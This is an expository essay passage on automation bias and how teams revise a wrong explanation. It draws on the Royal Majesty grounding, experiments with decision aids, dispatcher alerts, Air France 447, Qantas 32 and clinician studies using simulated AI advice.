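On the evening of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, reconstructs the voyage from testimony and instrument records.

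About an hour out of Bermuda, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellites and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using heading and speed, without accounting for drift. The receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room behind the bridge console. It also marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark. For the rest of the voyage, the map on the bridge showed the ship on its planned track while the wind and sea pushed it west.

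The checks the crew used on the GPS were not independent of it. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they read the coordinates off the GPS. They also relied on an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead-reckoning estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had switched modes, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed however far the ship drifted.

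A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 5:00 and 6:00 p.m. and found their positions only about a mile apart. The NTSB found no evidence of a Loran-C malfunction and concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two.

The contrary cues came in the last three hours. The officers expected to pass two buoys, BA and BB, that marked the shipping lanes.

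| Time (p.m.) | Cue | Response of the officer on watch |
|---|---|---|
| 7:20 | A radar target passes to the left, hidden by glare | Takes it for the BA buoy without seeing it |
| About 8:30 | A lookout reports a yellow light | Acknowledges the report and does nothing |
| Shortly after | Both lookouts report high red lights | Acknowledges the reports and does nothing |
| By 9:45 | No sign of the BB buoy | Tells the master he has seen it |
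| After 10:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead | Acknowledges the report and does nothing |
| 10:20 | The ship veers left, then sharply right | Takes over the steering by hand |

The ship grounded at 10:25. The red lights had been on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the lanes, some 30 miles away, normally can't see. A red light at night is odd only to someone who knows where the ship is supposed to be and works out what should be visible from there. Noticing the missing buoy depended even more on the frame, because the cue was the buoy's absence.

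The second officer testified that he told the master he had seen the buoy, although he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might not have picked it up. He had also cut the radar's range from 12 miles to 6 at the start of his watch. The NTSB says he would have detected Nantucket if the radar had been set to 12 miles. His reasons for not acting on the lights are less clear, so he may not have had an explanation for every cue.

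The chief officer's mistake on the previous watch is more troubling in some ways, because he was looking for confirmation and got it. The display showed when and where to expect the BA buoy, and a radar target appeared as predicted. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. That buoy should have exposed the error, but by coincidence it made the false position look more certain.

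The crew had more information than it used. The master asked the chief officer about the first buoy three times and the second officer about the second buoy twice, and each of them finally assured him that the ship had passed it. The lookouts reported what they saw, but when the master came to the bridge shortly after they had reported the lights, nobody mentioned the lights to him. The crews of two fishing boats had noticed a cruise ship where cruise ships rarely went. One of them tried to call it by radio in English, but they discussed its strange position only with each other, in Portuguese.

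The NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". It blamed over-reliance on automation, but also poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act. A crew without GPS might also have misread a buoy, and the use of GPS does not obviously explain the lie to the master. Better use of alarms might have helped, so the accident is a poor argument for having fewer machines. Someone had left the ship's depth alarm at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3. Correctly set, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The NTSB also thought the accident might have been avoided if the autopilot had compared the GPS with Loran-C and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. Such a comparison can catch a discrepancy that nobody predicted, provided the two sources are independent.

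### Whether a second person helps

Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues tested the expectation that two people watching the same instruments miss less than one person does. Students on a simplified flight simulator used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map for points to report and four gauges for readings in the red. A computer aid alerted them to these events and gave instructions for responding.

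In the first experiment, Skitka gave the aid to half of 80 students and let the rest work without it. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students who had it knew that it was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They guessed that the aid was about 82 per cent reliable, when the true figure was 94, so they had not trusted it blindly.

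The aid did help overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A manager who looked only at the total would have been right to install the aid, but would not have seen that people were now missing about 40 per cent of the events it failed to announce.

The second experiment, published in *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), compared 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. If each crew member had missed events at that average rate independently of the other, the crews would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events.

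There are ordinary reasons why they didn't. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot was busy with multiplication problems meant to stand in for other duties, though real second crew members are busy too. People may also make less effort when they share a task, a tendency called social loafing.

The experiment also tested whether training could reduce the bias. Telling people that they must check the aid's instructions did not reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Explaining omission and commission errors did reduce commission errors, to 2.59 from 3.84 under normal training. For commission errors, at least, this contradicts the unqualified claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. None of the training reduced omission errors, which makes sense because a missing instruction gives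 people nothing to check.

The participants were students with nothing at stake. Skitka says a companion study with professional pilots also found automation bias in crews, but that study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), 326 online workers predicted, alone or in groups and with an AI's help, whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The groups followed the AI's predictions more often than individuals did, whether those predictions were right or wrong, and were no more accurate. In their chats, some groups started from the AI's answer and others used it to settle disagreements. Groups whose members had more varied thinking styles relied on the AI less but were no more accurate than other groups.

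Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found instead that groups relied on AI less than individuals did. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students, 22 of whom worked individually with a simulated AI while the others formed six teams of four. The AI gave wrong answers to six of the puzzles. Discussion with other people improved performance more than the AI did. Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion. Also, people can often prove to one another that a puzzle's answer is wrong, which they can't do with a prediction about a stranger.

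Neither experiment tested whether a group would notice something, because the researchers had already told everyone the question. The crew experiment from 2000 is still the most direct evidence here on noticing, but it used a known signal, a gauge in the red.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that suited their work, and studies that did find the bias under such conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort.

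*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. On easy items where the AI was wrong, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60 per cent lower than the public's, after adjusting for factors such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. So the student experiments probably overstate how often trained people defer to a machine. But an easy task done with full attention is a poor model of keeping watch on a ship's bridge at night, and the *Royal Majesty*'s officers were experienced professionals.

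### Alerts that people ignore

People can also rely too little on a machine that is right. Emergency dispatchers must recognise from a telephone call that someone's heart has stopped, so that they can tell the caller how to start chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether software could help dispatchers in Copenhagen. Their model analysed each call and updated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a threshold, the software could alert the dispatcher on screen.

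Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. For 5,242 of the flagged calls, the researchers randomized whether the dispatcher saw the alert. They then excluded false alarms, repeat calls, calls where someone had already started CPR, and a few other groups. That left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1 per cent) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) when they did not. This small difference could easily be due to chance. In both groups, they took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, although the model had raised its alert about 20 seconds earlier.

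Over all the calls it processed, the model caught 85.0 per cent of arrests, while the dispatchers caught 77.5 per cent. Had the dispatchers followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more of the arrests in the trial. But about four in five alerts were false, so it was not unreasonable for a dispatcher to ignore some of them. Following them all would have added 1,519 emergency ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7 per cent. That seems a fairly modest increase for 54 more recognised arrests, though a busy service would have to decide whether it had enough ambulances.

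The trial by Blomberg and colleagues could easily have missed a real benefit of two or three percentage points, so it doesn't show that alerts are ineffective. They planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 per cent of these arrests. Even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points.

The trial also could not measure omission errors, because every arrest in the comparison was one the model had flagged. It therefore can't show whether dispatchers become less alert to arrests the model does not flag. Dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent of all arrests but more than 90 per cent of those in the trial. The exclusions make the two figures hard to compare exactly, but the gap suggests that dispatchers and the model tended to miss the same calls.

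Later research has not filled these gaps. In their September 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang describe growing interest in language models and in combining several kinds of data, but still call for prospective tests in real services. In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) evaluated an AI model for spotting strokes. Their study was retrospective and exploratory, so it can suggest what a model might catch but not what a dispatcher would do with the alert.

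Wildfire cameras are a simpler example of why machine detection is useful. Software scans images from cameras on towers and ridges for smoke and alerts a person when it finds some. Nobody can watch hundreds of camera feeds all night, so without the software a fire may go unreported until someone sees the smoke and phones. Smoke is a known signal, and the person can look at the image at once, so checking a false alert may take only a glance. A camera facing Mann Gulch might have shown the fire crossing the gulch before Dodge could see it, but someone would still have had to realise what the change from timber to dry grass meant for men on foot.

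### Four readers and one summary

An AI can make each member of a team better at noticing cues and still make the team as a whole worse at it. Suppose four people read the raw reports, one of which contains an important cue, and each has an independent 0.4 chance of catching it. The team misses the cue only if all four do, so its chance of catching it is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent.

If all four instead read the same AI summary, the cue is there 80 per cent of the time. When it is, each reader's chance of catching it rises to 0.7. Each person now catches the cue 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of the time, up from 40, but the team catches it only 0.8 × (1 − 0.3⁴) = 79 per cent of the time. All four miss the cue when the summary drops it, so the team can't catch it more than 80 per cent of the time, however carefully they read.

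If one team member keeps reading the raw reports, that person has a 40 per cent chance of catching the cue even when the summary has dropped it, which brings the team's chance of catching it back to about 87 per cent. Other ways of dividing the team between the raw reports and the summary raise that chance further.

| Reading the summary | Reading raw reports | Chance that the team catches the cue |
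|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 87.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 90.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 90.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 86.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 79.4% |

These numbers are invented, and a better summary would change the answer. If the summary kept the cue at least 88 per cent of the time, four people reading it would do at least as well as four people reading the raw reports. If it kept the cue 95 per cent of the time, they would catch it 94 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for those reading the raw reports. The calculation also ignores false alarms, which would probably increase with the number of people reading raw reports.

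The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that, given the same material, one person's chance of catching the cue does not depend on whether the others catch it. People with the same training and the same frame are unlikely to be that independent. If all four always catch or miss the same things, the team reading raw reports catches the cue only 40 per cent of the time and the team reading the summary catches it 56 per cent, so the summary helps. If the four act in unison like this on about a third of occasions and independently on the rest, the two teams catch the cue equally often.

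People may also miss the same things as the machine. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Beyond AI advice*, a reanalysis of ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. They compared giving people AI advice with having a person and the AI judge each case separately, while a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, decided when they disagreed. Separate judgement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than AI advice overall, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because people judging alone often made the same mistake. The tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time.

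The same thing could happen in the flood town. Suppose the cues the summary drops are the obscure ones, and someone reading the raw reports has a 0.1 chance of catching each of those and a 0.475 chance of catching each of the rest, which still averages 0.4. Keeping one person on the raw reports then gives the team an 81 per cent chance of catching a given cue, barely better than the 79 per cent it gets when everyone reads the summary. Putting all four on the raw reports also gives 81 per cent.

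The calculation also counts a cue as caught by the team as soon as one member catches it. On the *Royal Majesty*, the lookouts caught the red lights, but it made no difference. A lone reader of raw reports similarly has to persuade three colleagues of something that may not appear in their summary. With the original numbers, if the colleagues dismiss half of what only that reader has caught, the team's chance of catching a cue falls from 87 per cent to 82.

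## Revising a wrong explanation

Suppose the three colleagues listen to the one who read the raw reports, so all four now know about the muddy water behind the levee. While the boats are out on Mill Street, they still have to decide whether the water is a minor detail or a sign that their whole account of the night is wrong.

The psychologist Gary Klein and three colleagues described this step in *A Data-Frame Theory of Sensemaking* (2007). In their theory, a few early cues, called anchors, bring a frame to mind, and the frame then determines what people count as data and where they look next. People therefore begin explaining the data while they are still gathering them.

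In the flood town, the rising gauge and the first call from Mill Street suggest the usual flood. The team *elaborates* this frame by finding out details such as how deep the water is and who is still at home. When something doesn't fit, the team may *question* the frame. It might check whether the report is accurate, or realise that it has explained away several odd reports in half an hour. It then either *preserves* the frame, perhaps with a small repair ("a burst pipe in Eastside"), or *replaces* it, which is reframing. People often hold two frames for a while and look for a cue that would distinguish them, such as what an engineer with a torch could see at the foot of the levee.

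Reframing takes more work than changing a label because the team has to reconsider cues it discarded under the old frame, such as the repeated gauge readings and the wet lawn. If a filter has already removed those cues, a team that begins to doubt its frame has little evidence for building a new one.

Klein and his colleagues also held that experts reason much as novices do but have a richer stock of frames. If so, telling people to keep an open mind will help less than teaching them the explanation they lack. The theory is descriptive, based largely on studies of people at work. Almost any episode can be retold in its terms, so it is more useful for finding where a team got stuck than for predicting which teams will get stuck.

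### Fixation and reasonable persistence

In *Fixation Errors* (1990), Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three patterns of fixation, which means keeping a frame after cues contradict it. In "this and nothing else", people stay with one explanation and interpret every new cue to fit it. In "everything but that", they try several explanations but never the right one. In "everything is OK", they don't accept that there is a problem, which is roughly how the *Royal Majesty*'s second officer responded to a missing buoy.

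Hindsight makes it easy to find fixation in an accident, but some persistence is reasonable, because people who abandoned their explanation at every odd report would never finish anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the flood team is 95 per cent sure the levee is sound, and that a soaked lawn is five times as likely if the levee is failing. After the call about the lawn, the team should be 79 per cent sure, so it would be right to go on thinking the levee is probably sound. If the muddy water is also five times as likely with a failing levee, and the two reports are independent, the team's confidence should fall to 43 per cent.

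A team becomes fixated if it deals with each report separately. It blames a burst pipe for the lawn, goes back to being 95 per cent sure, and then blames rain for the mud. Each step looks sensible, but the team's doubts never accumulate.

A team can also have good reason to keep a belief but stop acting on it. A team that is 79 per cent sure the levee will hold still faces a 21 per cent chance of a flood around a care home with 40 residents, and should probably start moving them while it checks.

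### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident authority BEA, draws on the flight data and the cockpit voice recording, which searchers recovered from the seabed almost two years after the crash.

Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The readings came back within about a minute, but by then the pilots had put the aircraft into a climb that led to a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) and loses much of its lift. Pilots learn in their first hours of training to recover from a stall by pushing the nose down.

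The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot in the right seat, who was flying, had 2,936 hours of experience. The co-pilot in the left seat, who was monitoring, had 6,547 hours.

| Time (UTC) | Instruments and warnings | What the pilots said and did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects; stall warning sounds briefly, twice | Flying pilot: "I have the controls"; he pulls the nose up |
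| 2:10:16 | Fault screen lists several failures | Monitoring pilot: "we've lost the speeds"; he reads out messages, then asks for a descent |
| 2:10:36 | Left-hand speed is valid again; aircraft near 37,000 feet and climbing | Flying pilot has eased the nose down, but not enough to stop the climb |
| 2:10:51 | Stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | Flying pilot sets full thrust and pulls the nose up; nobody mentions the warning |
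| 2:11:37 | Aircraft rolling to the left | Monitoring pilot: "controls to the left"; he takes over, and the flying pilot takes control straight back |
| About 2:11:42 | Speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops; aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | Captain returns; flying pilot: "I have the impression we have speed" |
| 2:12:02 | Engines near idle | Flying pilot: "I have no more displays"; monitoring pilot: "we have no valid indications" |
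| After 2:13:32 | Aircraft nearing 10,000 feet | Both pilots move their sticks at once; flying pilot: "go ahead you have the controls" |
| 2:14:28 | Recording ends | |

The crew identified the first problem correctly. Within about ten seconds, both co-pilots had said that something was wrong with the speeds, but neither called for the procedure for that problem. BEA found that crews in earlier incidents of this kind had never applied the procedure's emergency steps in cruise either. Keeping the aircraft's attitude and thrust roughly as they were would have been enough to get through the fault.

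The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed and had rejected them, but the fault screen listed only the consequences, including the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust. The pilots had to infer the cause from a changing list, although the computers had in effect already found it. More machine interpretation would have helped, since one line reading "airspeed unreliable" might have sent the crew to the right page.

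The second problem was the stall, and BEA gives several reasons why the crew may not have recognised it. The stall warning had already sounded briefly twice just after the autopilot disconnected, when it seemed irrelevant. Crews in other incidents had dismissed it as false. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, so the pilots may not have noticed another sound. In normal operation the A330's computers prevent it from stalling, and although the monitoring pilot had read out that this protection was gone, the flying pilot may not have understood what that meant.

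The flying pilot may also have had a rival explanation, that the aircraft was going too fast. The rushing air fitted this, as did the shaking if he took it for a sign of high speed. The fault screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum. He reduced the thrust just before the long warning began, set it to full when the warning sounded, and later cut it to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Full thrust would suit a stall and idle thrust excessive speed, so he seems to have acted on each explanation in turn.

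The aircraft's systems then made both frames harder to test. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows a pilot which way to steer, had disappeared and come back, and it now indicated a climb. The stall warning was more misleading. When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. Pushing the nose down, the correct response, restored the readings and set the warning off again, while pulling the nose up stopped it. A pilot judging his actions by the warning would have concluded that pulling up was right. At least twice, the flying pilot responded to the returning warning by pulling up.

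A newcomer can sometimes see what people absorbed in a problem cannot, but the captain of the Air France jet had missed the climb that explained everything else. Emirates 24/7's *How pilots wrestled in vain to save Air France jet* reports that his first words on entering were "Hey what are you --". The warning was stopping as he arrived, and the co-pilots told him they had lost control and had "tried everything". BEA thinks he would have had to question them about the sequence of events, and there was no time. Soon afterwards, only a crew that fully understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

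No single explanation seems to have lasted long enough for anyone to be stuck on it, so if the flight was a case of fixation, as people often say, it was the "everything but that" kind. BEA writes that the failing attempts to understand and the breakdown of cooperation "fed on each other", which is very close to the loop Weick proposed for Mann Gulch. The co-pilots rarely told each other what they were trying to do. One pilot can't easily see the other's sidestick on this aircraft, so the monitoring pilot may not have known that his colleague was still pulling back.

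The recordings show what the pilots said, what they did with the controls and what sounded in the cockpit. BEA inferred what the pilots believed, and its report qualifies most of these inferences with "may" or "possible". The pilots did not say "stall", but they may have heard the warning and rejected it without saying so.

In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court held that the companies had not prepared the crew for an "extremely complex failure", and that the presiding judge said nothing could be held against the pilots. *Crash du vol AF447*, by the French pilots' union SNPL, a civil party to the case, notes that the court's findings included poor training for stalls at high altitude. Airbus (2026) announced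 an appeal to France's highest court, so the ruling was not final. The court and BEA largely agree about the training. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or handling a loss of airspeed readings at high altitude, and their stall exercises had taken place at low altitude, where they expected the stall warning, so in Klein's terms the crew lacked a frame that it could reach quickly.

### Qantas 32

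Seventeen months later another Airbus crew faced a far longer list of faults and landed safely. On 4 November 2010 an engine burst on Qantas flight 32, an A380 with 469 people aboard, a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and cut wiring, fuel lines and hydraulic lines. Dozens of messages appeared on the fault screen, many with a procedure attached. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2013), the crew needed about 50 minutes to get through them.

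The captain, Richard de Crespigny, describes the turning point in his book *QF32* (2012). The list of failures had grown too long to hold in mind, so he asked what still worked and pictured a much simpler aircraft made up of those parts. A list of failures has no natural end and gives a pilot little idea of what the aircraft can do. The crew could test the shorter list of working systems, and before landing they tried out how the damaged aircraft handled.

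The crew worked through the software's messages and overruled some of them. Several messages prompted them to move fuel between tanks, but they declined because they did not trust the damaged pipes. Unlike the pilots, the software had matched a remedy to each symptom without taking into account that the wing was full of holes.

De Crespigny's question may have helped, but it can't explain the difference between the two flights, and the account of it is his own. His aircraft remained controllable, and its airspeed readings were usable. He had daylight, five pilots in the cockpit including himself, and about an hour and three-quarters before landing. The Air France crew had less than a minute before the stall. The comparison does suggest that a crew needs somebody to keep the aircraft stable before anyone can rethink the explanation, since on Air France 447 the diagnosis and the flight path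 went wrong at the same time.

### Teams that update and clinicians who drift

A simulator can give every team the same emergency, which isn't possible when comparing two flights. In *More and Less Effective Updating* (2019), Marlys Christianson studied video recordings of 19 emergency-department teams treating a simulated patient who needed help to breathe. Every team had the same broken equipment, the hand-squeezed bag that pushes air into the lungs. The fault was easy to misread because, when squeezing the bag does no good, the patient may be getting worse or the bag may not be working, and these call for different responses.

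Teams varied in how well they revised their understanding. Christianson traced this to what she called trajectory management, roughly how a team steers the patient's care and its own inquiry at the same time. A team that stops treatment to investigate the bag can lose the patient, but a team that never pauses treatment keeps squeezing a bag that doesn't work. Christianson observed whole teams and gave each the same surprise, so her study addresses how teams revise a wrong explanation more directly than most of the evidence on AI does. But the teams didn't use AI, and a simulation with 19 teams can show a pattern without proving what caused it.

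People can also go wrong by changing explanations too quickly. *The Dynamics of Action-Oriented Problem Solving* (2009), by Jenny Rudolph, Bradley Morrison and John Carroll, started from observations of anaesthesia trainees who had to work out why a simulated patient was hard to ventilate. Some fixated on one diagnosis. Others, whom the researchers called vagabonds, moved from one diagnosis to the next without testing any of them. The successful trainees committed to a diagnosis, acted on it, and gave it up when the results contradicted it.

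The researchers then simulated this process mathematically. In the simulation, a clinician acts on the leading diagnosis, which takes time but also yields cues. Confidence in that diagnosis tends to reinforce itself because people read new cues in its favour. Alternatives gain plausibility as the clinician thinks of them and as contrary cues build up, and the clinician switches when one overtakes the leading diagnosis. The clinician fixates if alternatives develop too slowly. If they develop too fast, each new idea displaces the last before the clinician can see whether any treatment works.

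In the model, a moderate bias towards the current diagnosis helps. Without it, people would not stay with an idea long enough to learn whether it was wrong. Simple advice to "stay open" therefore looks doubtful. An AI system could push a team towards fixation by repeatedly supporting the leading explanation, or set it drifting between explanations by offering a new one every minute. This is an extrapolation, because the model represents one problem solver and includes no AI. The flying pilot's alternation between full and idle thrust does look more like drifting than fixation.

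### Thirty-five clinicians and a simulated AI

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested how clinicians change their minds when an AI offers advice. They recruited 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians from six American health systems for an online experiment. Each participant assessed 12 injured children in cases based on real ones. A recorded voice read the ambulance report and then the examination findings for about a minute and a half, after which participants had 30 seconds to finish. The researchers analyzed two decisions per case: whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. They excluded one participant who had technical trouble, leaving 816 decisions.

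Three cases had no AI support. Three had a display that collected the findings as the voice reported them and marked the abnormal ones. The other six had the same display plus a recommendation on each decision, which appeared when the voice stopped. Because the AI was simulated, the researchers could control its errors, and they made three of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
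|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

An odds ratio of 1.80 means the odds of a correct decision were 80 per cent higher. Clinicians were right about 55 per cent of the time without AI and about 65 per cent with information and recommendations. Information alone had no significant effect. But the experiment could not separate the two kinds of support, so it doesn't establish that the recommendation helped.

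The timing of the answers is another reason for caution about the headline figure. In the recommendation cases, the final answers that clinicians chose while the voice was still talking, before any recommendation had appeared, were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 or 56 per cent in the other two conditions. Part of the gap arises because this group excludes wrong answers that clinicians later corrected. But there were only 16 such corrections, and counting them as wrong answers lowers the 64 per cent only to about 61. The rest of the gap may be due to chance or a difference between the cases, and either would mean that the recommendations helped less than the headline figure suggests.

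Clinicians committed early, giving about half of their first answers after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs, before any examination findings. They changed only 89 of the 816 first answers (11 per cent). In a third of the decisions with a recommendation, they had answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and gave a wrong answer in 34 of them. They had already chosen 26 of those 34 answers before the recommendation appeared, so it could have produced at most eight, two where a clinician abandoned a right answer and six where the clinician had not yet answered. Most of the errors therefore began with early commitment rather than over-reliance on the AI. The AI may still have contributed to the other 26, because clinicians who might have reconsidered saw a recommendation that matched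 their answer.

The counts allow a rough check of that possibility. Each decision was yes or no, so a recommendation either matched or contradicted the answer a clinician had already chosen.

| Answer already chosen | Recommendation | Kept the answer | Changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct, so it disagreed | 51 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong, so it agreed | 26 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong, so it disagreed | 29 | 2 |

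Clinicians gave up 23 per cent of their wrong answers when the AI correctly disagreed and 4 per cent when it agreed with the wrong answer. They also abandoned few right answers when it wrongly disagreed, which suggests that they weighed the advice instead of deferring to it. One emergency physician said a divergent recommendation "made me step back and consider why the AI was recommending something". These are small numbers from 34 people who each made many decisions, and Mastrianni and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare them. It is also not known how many clinicians would have changed their answers without a recommendation.

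The experiment tested individuals, and it is hard to say which way a team would differ. Clicking an answer on a form is a weak commitment when it can be changed without penalty. A trauma leader who calls aloud for blood may find it harder to reverse the decision, because others have already started acting on the order. But a colleague at the bedside may object long before any software does. Some participants worried that going against the AI would cause distrust within the team, a pressure that is absent when someone works alone at a computer.

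### Whether an AI account closes inquiry or reopens it

Cheng and Houben (2026) argue in *Who's Sense is This?* that an AI account can end a group's inquiry too soon. A group's understanding starts vague and becomes clearer as people talk. A language model skips that stage and produces a clear statement at once, sometimes by assuming whatever is missing. In their example of a criminal investigation, the AI links clues into a story despite gaps in the chain of evidence. They ran no experiment but reason from earlier research on collaboration, which found that someone else's early insight can narrow a group's attention before anyone has checked it.

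Two experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues review offer some indirect support. In one, participants saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to move away from it when it was wrong. In the other, participants made their own decision first, and those with less time were less likely to accept the AI's advice. Under time pressure, participants seem to have favoured whichever view came first, the AI's or their own. None of them were experts in the tasks.

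The trauma experiment is better evidence for the opposite claim, that disagreement from an AI can make people reconsider. The participants were trained clinicians working on realistic cases, and some changed their answers when the AI disagreed. Still, they kept 51 of their 66 wrong answers when the AI correctly disagreed. The stall warning on Air France 447 was also correct, and it sounded for 54 seconds without anyone mentioning it. The clinicians had advantages that the pilots lacked. They were already considering the question that the recommendation addressed, they could see the findings beside it, and nothing else on the screen contradicted it. The pilots had already heard alarms that seemed false, and their flight director's guidance contradicted the warning.

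The two claims are compatible because they describe different moments. An explanation that arrives before the team has formed a view is likely to become its frame, while one that arrives later and disagrees gives the team a second frame to consider. The evidence is better for the second case, but tools that summarise emergency calls as they come in create the first. Such tools could plausibly lead teams to settle on an explanation too early, but this is largely untested. The information display in the trauma experiment did no measurable harm, but it only listed findings and did not explain what was wrong with the child.

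Some of those clinicians considered the display more or less objective and were suspicious only of the recommendations. People might trust a fluent summary in the same way, even though it involves much more interpretation. They might also miss a change in the explanation. If a model rewrites its summary every few minutes, the 9:40 version may describe a failing levee where the 9:35 version described surface water, in the same tone and with nothing to mark the change. A human analyst who reversed a forecast would normally tell the crew, which would prompt them to reconsider what they had done based on the old one. Without that prompt, the four people in the flood town might leave both boats on Mill Street even with the right explanation on the screen.

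## One shared picture for many agencies

The two boats in the flood town belong to the fire service. The police decide which roads to close, the ambulance service would have to find beds for 40 care-home residents, and the town council would have to open a shelter. Each agency has its own staff, radio channel and reports. To keep them from working against one another, the emergency operations centre maintains a common operational picture, a map, log or display that several agencies use as their joint account of an incident. It is often a map with a checklist beside it, showing where the hazard is, where crews and vehicles are, and which requests for help are still open.

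Agencies can draw different conclusions from the same picture. If the log records that Mill Street is under waist-deep water, a boat crew learns that it can get in and an ambulance crew learns that it can't.

### How officers build the picture

Two Dutch studies recorded officers building a shared picture during exercises. Kalkman (2019), in *Sensemaking questions in crisis response teams*, ran six exercises for teams of police, fire, health, municipal and military officers. Each team dealt with a possible chemical attack at a train station and a partial collapse of balconies in a concert hall. Meetings typically opened with a question such as "Shall we construct a picture?" Then either a "neutral" information officer presented the main facts or each service reported what it knew. The team discussed what the facts meant only afterwards, for example whether an attack or bad construction had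 caused the balconies to collapse.

In the opening round, officers present their information as plain fact, but they have already chosen what to mention. At the concert hall, the health officer gave the number of wounded and the likely age of the audience, while the municipal officer pointed out a second full theatre 50 metres down the road. Kalkman also found that, besides understanding the incident, these officers had to work out their own role in it and what difference their actions would make, which a map can't show them.

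The other study, *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking* (Wolbers and Boersma, 2013), draws on observations of ten exercises in field command centres and interviews with eight of the officers. A field command centre is at the scene and is smaller than an emergency operations centre, but the services also meet there to agree on an account of the situation. Three of the exercises show how much their interpretations could differ.

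| What the officers shared | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gas leak in a block of flats: keep people 500 metres away | Fire officer: a safe first precaution, which he can reduce later | Police officer: too many side roads to close and too few people to close them |
| Ship leaking toxic gas near a stranded fishing boat: put up a water screen | Fire officer: the people are safe, so there is enough time | Medical officer: everyone must come off at once, before the screen stops |
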